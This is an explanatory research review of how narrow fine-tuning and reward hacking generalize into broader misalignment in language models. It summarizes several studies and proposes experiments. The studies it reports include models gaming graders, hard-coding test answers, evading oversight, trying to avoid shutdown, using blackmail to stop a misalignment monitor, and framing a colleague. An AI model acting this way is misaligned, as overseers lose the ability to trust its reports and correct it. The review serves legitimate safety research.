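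These correlations are between batch averages, which vary less than individual prompts, and they come from whichever layer gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. A more serious problem is that some prompts, such as requests for advice, leave more room for a harmful answer than others, such as requests to translate a sentence. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so open-endedness could explain part of the correlation. The control on the original models cannot rule this out, because those models seldom give harmful answers even when the prompt leaves room for them. Li and colleagues found no such link between distance and open-endedness for insecure code, so the four combinations that used it provide the cleanest evidence.

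The researchers also compared fine-tuning with two ways of making a model behave badly through its prompt alone: instructing it to be evil and showing it eight examples of evil answers. The table gives the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure-code data, this time on a broader set of 2,000 prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown evil answers |
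|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil character, since only fine-tuning produced a consistent negative correlation between distance and harm. But the averages for the other two methods hide large differences. In Olmo, distance predicted harm about as well when the model was merely instructed to be evil as it did after fine-tuning, so the correlation there may have little to do with what the model learned from insecure code. The comparison is evidence against a character that appears equally on every prompt, but not against one that fine-tuning strengthens more on some prompts than on others.

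The spread of misalignment depends on the form of the training data as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as programming exercises instead of advice, misalignment on the usual open-ended questions fell by an average of 52.5%. The format of the question also matters. Betley and colleagues found that their models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the question required an answer in the form of a Python string, including models that had seemed aligned on the plain questions.

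Distance does not predict harm well when the meaning of the prompt stays fixed. Li and colleagues paraphrased the eight standard questions or added random tokens to them. This changed the harm scores considerably, but the correlation between distance and harm across these variants ranged only from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores on other prompts did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but researchers can calculate it only after the harmful training.

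### Predicting the score of each question

Zhang and colleagues predicted how harmless a model's answers to individual questions would be after fine-tuning on financial advice or insecure code. For each question, they measured how strongly its activation pointed along 150 random directions, then used those 150 numbers in a simple regression. They tested both text-only pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions, in three combinations of model and dataset. All three used 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, with either 1,414 general questions or 320 questions about harmful subjects.

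A regression on the pretrained models' activations explained 27% to 48% of the variation between questions it had not been fitted to. With activations from the instruction-trained models, it explained 22% to 52%. In the largest test, the regression's typical error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with about 26 for guessing the average for every question. The similar results for the two kinds of model suggest that much of the useful information was present before instruction training.

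The regression did not use the distance between a question and the training data, so it may have learned which questions tend to get harmful answers from any model. The pretrained models' harmlessness scores did correlate, at about 0.3, with the scores after narrow training. But the later scores also differed between datasets, so the question alone cannot fully explain them.

In another experiment, closer to the two-dimensional example, Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning moved the activations of the training prompts and test questions. The more a question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar their directions of movement were. At a middle layer, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the movements were, compared with 3% when random directions replaced the training prompts' main directions.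 At the last layer, the overlap curve explained only 26%. This is fairly direct evidence that the effect of a narrow update on a prompt depends on how the model already represents that prompt, although the experiment measured movement inside the network rather than harm.

### Why a narrow lesson may be harder to learn

These results do not explain why the model's behavior changes beyond giving bad medical advice. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper supports this with measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if it fits the training data with only a small change to the weights, and stable if it still fits when the weights are disturbed.

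The two-dimensional example shows how a general solution could be more efficient. Changing **w** by (0.5, 0) raised the medical score by 0.5 and the dieting score by 0.4. To raise the medical score by 0.5 and leave the dieting score alone, **w** would have to change by (0.5, −0.67). That change is about 0.83 long instead of 0.5. In general, if the cosine similarity between the two prompts is *c*, the narrow change has to be

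1 / √(1 − *c*²)

times as long. The factor is 1 when the prompts are unrelated, 1.67 when *c* = 0.8 and 3.2 when *c* = 0.95. The more alike the model represents two prompts, the more it costs to treat them differently. If nothing in the training data shows the right answer to the dieting question, training also has no error to correct there.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice with many schedules for the size of each update. They checked whether any run both fitted the advice better than another and stayed better aligned. On sets of at least 200 questions, the largest such advantage was about 1.5 to 4 points out of 100, so they found no useful alternative. They varied only the schedule, and different data might still produce a narrow solution. They suggest that the harmful behaviour spreads because the fine-tuning examples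 are too uniform to show where it should stop. A similar lack of variety caused the CoinRun agents' errors.

The argument from efficiency explains why a change would spread to similar prompts, but not why a model would represent insecure code and a wish to enslave humanity as similar. According to the pretraining hypothesis, the model learns that link from its pretraining corpus.

### Persona features

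In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this kind of link in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation into a few parts, each along one of 2.1 million directions called features. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the representations that matter for generalization to form during pretraining.

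They then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples, using 44 prompts that might draw misaligned answers. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers 57% of the time, without any harmful training. Steering fine-tuned models away from it reduced their misalignment.

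Unlike a correlation, steering shows that a feature can cause the behaviour. But the toxic persona feature doesn't account for all the effects of fine-tuning. Steering with it led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts but not to make factual errors, which were common in models trained on bad advice. Several of the other strong features represented sarcasm, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model.

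The researchers explain the spread in the same way as the pretraining hypothesis does, and they found some support in reinforcement learning. Rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate advice also made it broadly misaligned, even though a reward carries far less information than a full example answer. It seems unlikely that so little information could build a bad character from nothing. (The company's separate experiment with reward hacking in reinforcement learning appears in "Reinforcement learning of language models in hackable environments".)

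Vetter and colleagues repeated the steering experiments on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In the largest, Gemma 3, steering with one feature related to "uncensored" or evil chatbots raised the misalignment rate to 62%, while fine-tuning raised it to at most 35%. Only about a fifth of the features they picked for their meaning caused misalignment, but random features from the same pool almost never did.

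They also fine-tuned models on the web documents that most strongly activated these features, which tests the pretraining hypothesis more directly. Stories of villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The model may therefore have features learned from human stories, but training on more such stories isn't enough to make it act on them.

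The difference could come from the question-and-answer format or from the fact that a language model wrote the artificial examples. A result from Zhang and colleagues supports the first explanation. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written on Stack Exchange, and the models became broadly misaligned. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to strengthen a toxic character, so some of the change may come from the model losing part of its earlier safety training.

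That possibility makes any single misalignment score harder to interpret. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability, and that results depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. The study measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

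### Whether different datasets have the same effect inside the model

Li and colleagues found that how closely models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets resemble one another internally depends on the format of the data. Earlier work had found that such models were similar, as they should be if every harmful dataset strengthened the same character. Li and colleagues calculated a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model from its activations. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

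Removing these directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice had mixed effects on its misalignment rate. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. If all misaligned models shared a single direction, both removals would have had similar effects.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found more in common between misaligned models by looking at attention heads, which move information between tokens. The paper ranked heads by their contribution to each model's misalignment direction, and three of the five highest-ranked positions were the same in every fine-tuned model. Activity at these positions in one misaligned model could also partly replace the corresponding activity in another. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because the same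 heads can carry different information. They suggest that fine-tuning often reuses existing mechanisms, whether or not those mechanisms represent one character.

The persona and distance accounts could both be right. Fine-tuning might strengthen a few existing features, with the increase largest on prompts that resemble the training data. Researchers could test this by measuring the toxic-persona feature on each of the 822 prompts and checking whether it increases less on prompts farther from the training data.

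### Models without assistant training

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) summarizes the persona selection model, a theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training draws out and refines one of them. On this theory, the model learns to imitate a villain during pretraining, and later training determines whether it acts as the villain or the assistant. The paper notes that the theory does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

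*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad advice made a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests, about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. This is evidence that misalignment can spread without earlier safety training, but the helpful-only model had still been trained as an assistant.

Betley and colleagues tested the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no assistant training. After training on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did when the questions were placed inside a small web application. Some answers were hard to classify, such as code that displayed "join my cult", which is both a security hole and a misaligned reply. To exclude answers whose only fault was insecure code, the researchers raised the minimum coherence score from 50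 to 95 out of 100 and checked by hand that most of the remaining cases contained something worse.

In later experiments, reported on conference slides, Betley and colleagues changed only the speakers' names in the fine-tuning conversations. The table shows how often the pretrained model gave misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuning data | Speakers named "User" and "Assistant" | Speakers named "User_1" and "User_2" |
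|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Insecure code | 58.2% | 5.6% |

The name "Assistant" increased the misalignment rate about tenfold, even though nobody had trained this model to be an assistant. The pretrained model must already have associated something with the word, perhaps from text about helpful servants or about AI. Insecure code may look like a betrayal when it comes from an "Assistant" but like an ordinary programmer's mistake when it comes from "User_2". Without the name, insecure code still produced more misalignment than secure code, but only by 4 percentage points.

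These results show that emergent misalignment can occur without a separate stage of assistant training. The idea of an assistant may still matter, since a model can learn it in pretraining. Some pretraining corpora may also include chatbot conversations, which would give the model direct training on examples of an assistant's replies.

### Whether the representations must come from text

The spread of misalignment can be predicted from pretrained activations, which shows that existing representations affect how it spreads. We can't tell from the experiments in this section whether only text pretraining could produce such representations, because they all started with models that had already learned from text.

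The theory behind the distance measure was first developed for extremely wide networks with random starting weights. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to pretrained models. As *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) explains, training such a wide network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also found that similarities between images stayed fairly stable while a network learned to recognize handwritten digits, a task that involves no text pretraining. A network trained from scratch should therefore also apply what it learns from one input to others that it represents as similar.

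In an untrained network, which inputs are treated as similar depends only on the network's design and the raw input. A game-playing agent might treat two screens as similar because they have the same colours, which is consistent with the failure of Atari agents on recoloured games. A pretrained language model can treat two prompts as similar because of what they mean, even if they share few words. This gives pretraining an important role in the distance account, but training on many varied tasks might also teach a network to group situations by meaning. A narrow change can spread without natural text, as it did in the small network that Askin and colleagues trained from scratch on an artificial language.

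Researchers could use the same method on an agent like AdA, which learned from billions of simulated tasks. They would record its activations in many worlds, train it to exploit one flawed reward, and check whether it then looked for exploits mainly in worlds it had represented as similar to the one with the flawed reward. A control agent would receive the same extra training with a sound reward. A strong correlation between similarity and exploit-seeking would mean that varied tasks can also produce representations through which reward hacking spreads. It would not settle what causes emergent misalignment, because such an agent might never have learned anything about harming people.

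For language models, a test that needs less compute would use copies of one model saved at different points in pretraining. Researchers could fine-tune each copy on the same bad advice until all of them gave it equally often, then compare how far misalignment had spread beyond that advice. If it spread further in copies that grouped prompts more by meaning and less by wording, the result would support the pretraining hypothesis, since all the copies are the same size. The test still could not separate the effects of the corpus's content from those of its variety.

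## Language models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking

Most of the training data in the last section consisted of bad advice or insecure code, with no grader to exploit. Researchers have also fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking. Each example pairs a task and its flawed scoring rule with an answer that exploits the rule. Because the researchers choose the answers, they can control how many kinds of exploits a model sees, which is hard to do when the model must discover exploits itself (see "Reinforcement learning of language models in hackable environments"). The drawback is that the model only imitates hacks and is never rewarded for them.

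### The first transfer experiments

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, present their work as the first study of whether reward hacking generalizes. They built eight sets of questions with fixed choices, four for training and four for testing. In the training sets, a model scored well by doing one of the following:

- agreeing with the user's opinion;
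- agreeing with the user's factual mistake;
- answering as a person would who had missed a recent event;
- picking whichever answer the grader had said would earn the most points.

The four test sets allowed more serious hacks. In two, the model could take an unethical action to win approval or a reward. In the third, it could choose a program that hard-coded the expected test results instead of one that solved the problem. In the fourth, it acted as an email assistant and could hide a complaint about its conduct.

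The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 150 examples from each training set. GPT-4 had written the answers after being told to seek human approval. In about half of the examples, the honest answer scored highest. When the examples included written reasoning, the fine-tuned model hacked on 35% of questions from sets it had not trained on, compared with 25% when they did not. Across these tests and others that put the examples in the prompt, hacking was 1.3 to 2 times as common as with the best baseline.

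One baseline was a model trained on helpful, honest and harmless answers to the same questions. In most settings this training also increased hacking, perhaps because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, or because it improved the model's ability to interpret the questions. Comparing only with the model before fine-tuning would therefore have exaggerated the effect of the hacking examples.

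Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also trained a version of the model on its own answers. It wrote five answers to each question, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, hacking on the four test sets was 2.6 times as common on average, though the increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email assistant set to 19 on the set about choosing programs. The model also referred more often in its written reasoning to the user's beliefs and to how its answer would be evaluated. The researchers suggest that training on several hackable tasks most strengthens the kinds of reasoning that raise scores on all of them, which is close to the task diversity hypothesis.

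The test sets resemble the training sets more than their subjects suggest. The model always chose between fixed options, and the prompt usually indicated which one would be rewarded, so a model could do well by learning to pick that option. This rule is broader than a single trick, but following it doesn't require looking for a flaw.

According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on a curriculum of increasingly exploitable tasks, from simple forms of gaming up to interference with the reward itself. Success on the easier tasks made later exploitation more likely, and the models occasionally tampered with their reward without having been trained to. Wang and colleagues regard this as direct evidence that models can learn a reusable way of exploiting rewards from a flawed evaluator. However, each new stage of a curriculum adds both training and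 another kind of exploit, and brings the model closer to the final test. The experiment shows that hacking can escalate, but it doesn't isolate how much of the escalation comes from the variety of exploits.

Later experiments used stronger models and exploits that take some skill. Some also tested for misbehaviour where the model had nothing to gain.

### From harmless hacks to harmful ones

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tests whether minor hacks lead to serious ones. The researchers had a language model generate 8,993 tasks in which an AI agent chooses from a list of commands. Each prompt explains how the reward is calculated and makes clear that the possible hack is unethical and forbidden. Some tasks also include oversight, so the agent has to avoid detection to keep its reward.

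Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks where hacking would do only minor harm, half of them with oversight, made it hack more often on new tasks where hacking required serious harm and evading oversight. Its rate of successful hacking on these new tasks rose from 28% to 78%. When none of the training tasks had oversight, the rate rose from 23% to 50%. The model had seen no examples of evading oversight in that second experiment, so it had learned more than to repeat particular steps.

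Independent contractors checked 50 of the tasks and judged 22 of the 25 hackable ones to be reliable. Errors in the rest could not account for such large increases. The similarity of the tasks is a bigger concern, since one process generated them all in the same format, with prompts that make the scoring rule much more prominent than usual. The result is good evidence that hacking spreads from minor to serious harm within this format, but weaker evidence that it does so in tasks that look different.

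*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used more varied tasks and tested for a wider range of behaviour. Its dataset has over a thousand examples of harmless hacks on short writing and programming tasks. In one example, the user asks for a haiku that will be graded on its syllables and its number of nature-related words, and the answer is little more than a string of such words. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on these examples.

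The models then hacked in new settings. For instance, when they could choose who graded their work, they preferred less knowledgeable graders. Choosing such a grader and padding a haiku are entirely different techniques, so this behavior is close to general reward hacking.

The spread to other misalignment was less consistent. GPT-4.1 sometimes encouraged a user to poison her husband or tried to avoid being shut down, though nothing in its training data was harmful. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) likewise describes the dataset as leading to new hacks and only "sometimes" to unrelated harm. On the standard open-ended questions, most of the misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 came in response to just two, about ruling the world and about gender roles. ("Comparisons across model sizes" compares the four models.)

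Taylor and colleagues also tested the two kinds of task separately. Models trained only on the programming hacks showed no emergent misalignment, those trained only on the writing hacks showed some, and those trained on both showed the most. Task diversity could explain this result, but so could the number of examples, since the full dataset is larger than either part. Format could also matter, as it did for Li and colleagues, because a poem is closer in form than a program to a question about ruling the world.

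The standard questions may also have missed some effects of the programming hacks. Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but larger tests of specific behaviours showed that discrimination had increased by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Models fine-tuned on bad mathematics answers also gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but deception increased by 31% on the same scale.

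### Ability and propensity

A model may hack more after fine-tuning because it has become better at finding exploits or more inclined to use them. This distinction matters little in the experiments of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, where hacking only meant choosing an option. In the low-harm experiment, the agent had to work out which commands would raise its reward and how to avoid detection, so both changes could have contributed to the increase in hacking.

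*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, separates the two with a simple comparison. The group created djinn, a collection of about 750 programming problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each type has a checking program that is vulnerable to it, and a secure checker shows whether a submission really solves the problem. The exploits range from trivial to hard for the best open models of the time. Every problem contains a hint, often disguised as a specification or an error message, that could in principle let a model work out the flaw.

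EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. It started with Qwen3 models of 4 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20b and 120b. The GPT-OSS models use a mixture-of-experts design, and their names give total parameters. The smaller Qwen model was too weak at programming to be worth studying further. The table shows approximate exploit rates on the new types for two of the other models after fine-tuning.

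| Model | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 35% | 25% | About 0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | Under 5% | Under 0.15 |

The rate when asked roughly measures ability, and the last column roughly measures propensity. The two models were about equally able to exploit the new flaws, but GPT-OSS-20b did so far more often without being asked. A model with a low propensity to hack may perform below its ability when asked, and the exploits it finds on request may differ from those it uses unprompted. Even so, a fivefold difference is too large for these problems alone to explain.

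After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models exploited the new flaws significantly more often whether or not EleutherAI asked them to, whereas Qwen models did so more often only when asked. In general, fine-tuning made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. A few exceptions included one type of exploit that both Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b managed only after fine-tuning.

This result is hard to explain by any single cause. Both models were pretrained on text and fine-tuned on the same 13 types of exploit, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning on a variety of exploits is enough to make the propensity spread. Size cannot explain the difference either, since the model with the lower propensity has more parameters. The model families differ in their pretraining data and in their later training, and we cannot determine from EleutherAI's experiment which of these is responsible.

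*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports on three Qwen models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that learned to override the program checking their answers. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, they instead wrote the visible test answers into their code. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. The rate rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning.

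The researchers conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards and not just one technique. That is plausible, but copying visible answers is an easy and familiar shortcut, whereas the model must work out many djinn exploits from a hint. The Qwen models may hack unprompted mainly when the hack is obvious. Some apparent hacks may also be unintentional. In its own reinforcement learning runs, EleutherAI found that many were genuine attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed an inadequate test.

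### From accidental to deliberate exploits

EleutherAI's later experiment, *Reward hacking indicators*, tracked GPT-OSS-20b throughout fine-tuning on an expanded version of djinn, with 14 types of exploit for training and 10 for testing. When the model was not prompted to hack, its exploit rate on the test types rose from about 0.03% at the first saved checkpoint to 6.6% at checkpoint 44 and 61% at checkpoint 228.

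The model's reasoning changed over the same period. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The share of exploits with no such words fell from 62.5% at checkpoint 15 to 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that fooled the checker, while later ones looked deliberate. A rising exploit rate can therefore hide a shift from accidental to deliberate exploits. However, a model may also exploit a flaw on purpose without using any of the listed words.

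Two control models, one trained on ordinary benchmark data and the other on "misaligned" versions of such data, never exceeded a 10% rate on any type of exploit. This suggests that the training exploits mattered, but the controls had not trained on djinn problems, so they were also less familiar with the format. A model trained on honest solutions to the same problems would have been a better control. EleutherAI calls the training data the "test split" in one place, although it states elsewhere that the training and test exploits did not overlap. The figures warrant some caution until that is resolved.

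Training on synthetic documents that describe exploits seems to improve a model's hacking ability less than fine-tuning on examples that demonstrate them. In August 2026, EleutherAI built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* by training Qwen3-8B further on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking, including almost 3,000 on the djinn exploits. It then restored the model's conversational skills with ordinary examples. When asked to hack and given a description of the flawed checker, the model succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the original Qwen3-8B.

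Most of the fine-tuned model's exploits were of the three types that the original model already used. The training documents described other types, but did not enable the model to carry them out. The training also roughly halved the rate at which it solved problems honestly, from 15.3% to 7.9%, so a general loss of ability may have hidden some of what it learned. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that documents discussing hacking without demonstrating it could make a model hack more or less often.

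### More examples and more kinds of task

The number of examples in a dataset is a poor measure of its variety. Suppose a developer has 400 examples in which a program stores the expected test results instead of calculating them. Adding another 4,000 would show the model the same trick in many more problems, but a single rule would still cover them all. Adding 40 examples that flatter a human judge would make the dataset only slightly larger, but that rule would no longer cover everything. The argument for task diversity depends on adding examples that the existing rule doesn't cover.

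Betley and colleagues tested the effect of the number of examples by fine-tuning models on smaller sets of insecure code. They kept the total number of training steps the same, so models with fewer examples saw each one more often. For instance, training on 500 examples 12 times takes as many steps as training on 6,000 examples once. Models that saw fewer distinct examples were less misaligned, so repetition is a poor substitute for new examples, perhaps because a model can memorize a small set. Every example contained the same kind of misconduct, so the comparison cannot show what effect adding a second kind would have.

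The length of training also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested models throughout fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early often prevented it. In EleutherAI's experiments, GPT-OSS-20b was exploiting 35% of the new flaws by checkpoint 76. If checkpoint numbers correspond to training steps, it had seen about 300 examples by then, half of its training set. General reward hacking may therefore need less training than emergent misalignment, though the models and data are too different for a direct comparison.

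Examples of the same kind can also differ in their effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the harmful examples from a dataset could lower a model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. Two datasets of equal size and apparently equal variety could therefore have quite different effects. Researchers comparing datasets would need several random samples at each size to be confident that size caused the difference.

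*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that broad misalignment also depended on the proportion of training data that was incorrect. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment. Harmless data may be less effective against reward hacking. In the low-harm experiment, the researchers mixed about 10,000 simple addition problems into their training data to avoid triggering OpenAI's safety filter. Hacking still spread widely, although the agent tasks made up only about 7% of the examples. However, the addition problems were very short and looked nothing like the agent tasks, so they may have had little effect on the model's behavior in those tasks.

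Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closest to comparing training on one kind of hack with training on several. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 of its own answers that agreed with a user's opinion, and compared it with a model trained on 500 unselected answers to the same questions. The first model hacked more than the second on most of the other datasets, including those about unethical actions. It did not hack more on choosing programs or handling email, the datasets least like its training data. Training on four datasets together, with 600 examples in total and no written reasoning, increased hacking on those two as well.

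The task diversity hypothesis predicts that pattern, since adding kinds of hack extended the spread to less similar tasks while the number of examples hardly changed. But the difference could come from the source of the answers, because GPT-4 wrote them for the four sets and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its own for the single set. One kind of hack also spread a long way by itself, further than we would expect from the argument about cost. A pretrained model may already associate flattery with other ways of pleasing a judge.

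*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that training a model on code gaming, sycophancy and needlessly long answers together produced more hacking than training on any one of them. The researchers take this as a sign that experience of exploitation accumulates. But the model trained on all three had practised every behaviour it was tested on, so its higher rates may reflect only that direct training, not generalization. Testing whether variety helps hacking generalize would require kinds of hack that none of the models had practised.

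The djinn collection could provide such a test. Researchers could use its 13 training types to make three datasets of 360 examples each, containing 1, 4 and 12 types of exploit. They would train a copy of GPT-OSS-20b on each dataset for the same number of steps, and another copy on honest solutions to the same problems. They would then test every copy on the 13 unused types, with and without a request to look for exploits. If the unprompted exploit rate rose with the number of types while the rate on request stayed level, variety would be increasing the models' propensity to exploit and not just their skill. Repeating the experiment with different single types would guard against one unusually influential exploit skewing the result. Adding essays or advice to the training data would show whether variety of subject has an effect beyond variety of exploit.

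## Reinforcement learning of language models in hackable environments

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and an exploit becomes more frequent because it earns reward, whereas fine-tuning on examples shows the model hacks that somebody else wrote. Developers are most likely to cause reward hacking through reinforcement learning, so these experiments come closest to the problem they face. But the experiments are harder to control, because a model that never finds an exploit learns nothing about hacking. Some researchers therefore describe the exploits to the model beforehand, and others choose environments where it can find them on its own.

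Reinforcement learning can greatly affect how often models exploit their environments, even when pretraining and size stay the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining and 671 billion total parameters. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Pretraining and size cannot explain this gap, but reinforcement learning may not be the only reason for it, because the two models differ in all of their later training.

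### Contest programming with three planted flaws

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack in its production coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because the company's models and environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it with open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

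The researchers used two sizes of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion total parameters. Olmo's developers publish copies of the model from every stage of training, so the researchers could add documents between pretraining and assistant training.

The training problems came from programming contests. A submission earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for presenting its reasoning in the right format. The researchers planted three flaws in the testing software, and each let a wrong program pass whatever the problem was. The models learned about these flaws in one of two ways:

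- **From the prompt.** The instructions described the three exploits in detail but told the model not to use them.
- **From synthetic documents.** The researchers trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits. They then taught it to follow instructions and began reinforcement learning without mentioning the exploits again.

With the prompt, all four models learned to hack in most runs, despite the instruction not to. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The documents did teach the models about the exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models trained on the documents mentioned the specific exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. Despite this knowledge, they almost never used the exploits before reinforcement learning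 unless the prompt encouraged them to.

### The averaged misalignment score

Golechha and colleagues measured emergent misalignment with six tests adapted from Anthropic's study. Their "malign generalisation score" is the unweighted average of the six misalignment rates. Two of the tests ask the model questions. Two others, which contributed heavily to the score, each put the model in a workplace scenario. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes versions of both scenarios. In one, a company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment inside the model, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation. In the other, the model is a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can fabricate a violation.

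The table shows the rates, as percentages, for the document runs that learned to hack and for some of the most misaligned prompt runs.

| Model | Source of knowledge | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, run 1 | Documents | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo-7B, run 2 | Documents | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
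| Olmo-32B, run 1 | Documents | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo-32B, run 2 | Documents | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Olmo-7B | Prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo-32B | Prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

For the first Olmo-7B run, the four rates in the table add up to 77, with 65 of those points coming from a single scenario. Dividing 77 by the six tests gives 12.8, so the other two tests must have contributed almost nothing. The same is true of the other runs.

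After learning from documents, Olmo-7B scored about twice as high as Olmo-32B. On the five tests other than the colleague scenario, Olmo-7B averaged 2.4% and 4.2%, and Olmo-32B averaged 2.5% and 3.8%. The difference therefore comes almost entirely from how readily each model framed a colleague. In the prompt runs, however, Olmo-32B scored higher.

Golechha and colleagues also trained control models using the same reinforcement learning with the flaws removed. After learning from documents and then hacking, Olmo-32B became significantly more misaligned than its control. The result for the first Olmo-7B run was less clear, because its control had also become more misaligned. In the prompt runs, GPT-OSS-120B's misalignment hardly increased.

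The researchers fairly call these results inconsistent. The averages are low, but the grader counted only clear ill intent, such as deliberate harm or seeking power, and ignored confused answers that earlier graders had marked as misaligned. Fine-tuning Olmo-32B on insecure code, the standard method of producing emergent misalignment, raised its misalignment score by only about 4 percentage points, roughly the same effect as learning to hack had in this model. In small samples, telling a hacking Olmo-32B that it was taking a test also reduced its misalignment, so some of the models may have behaved better because they recognized a test.

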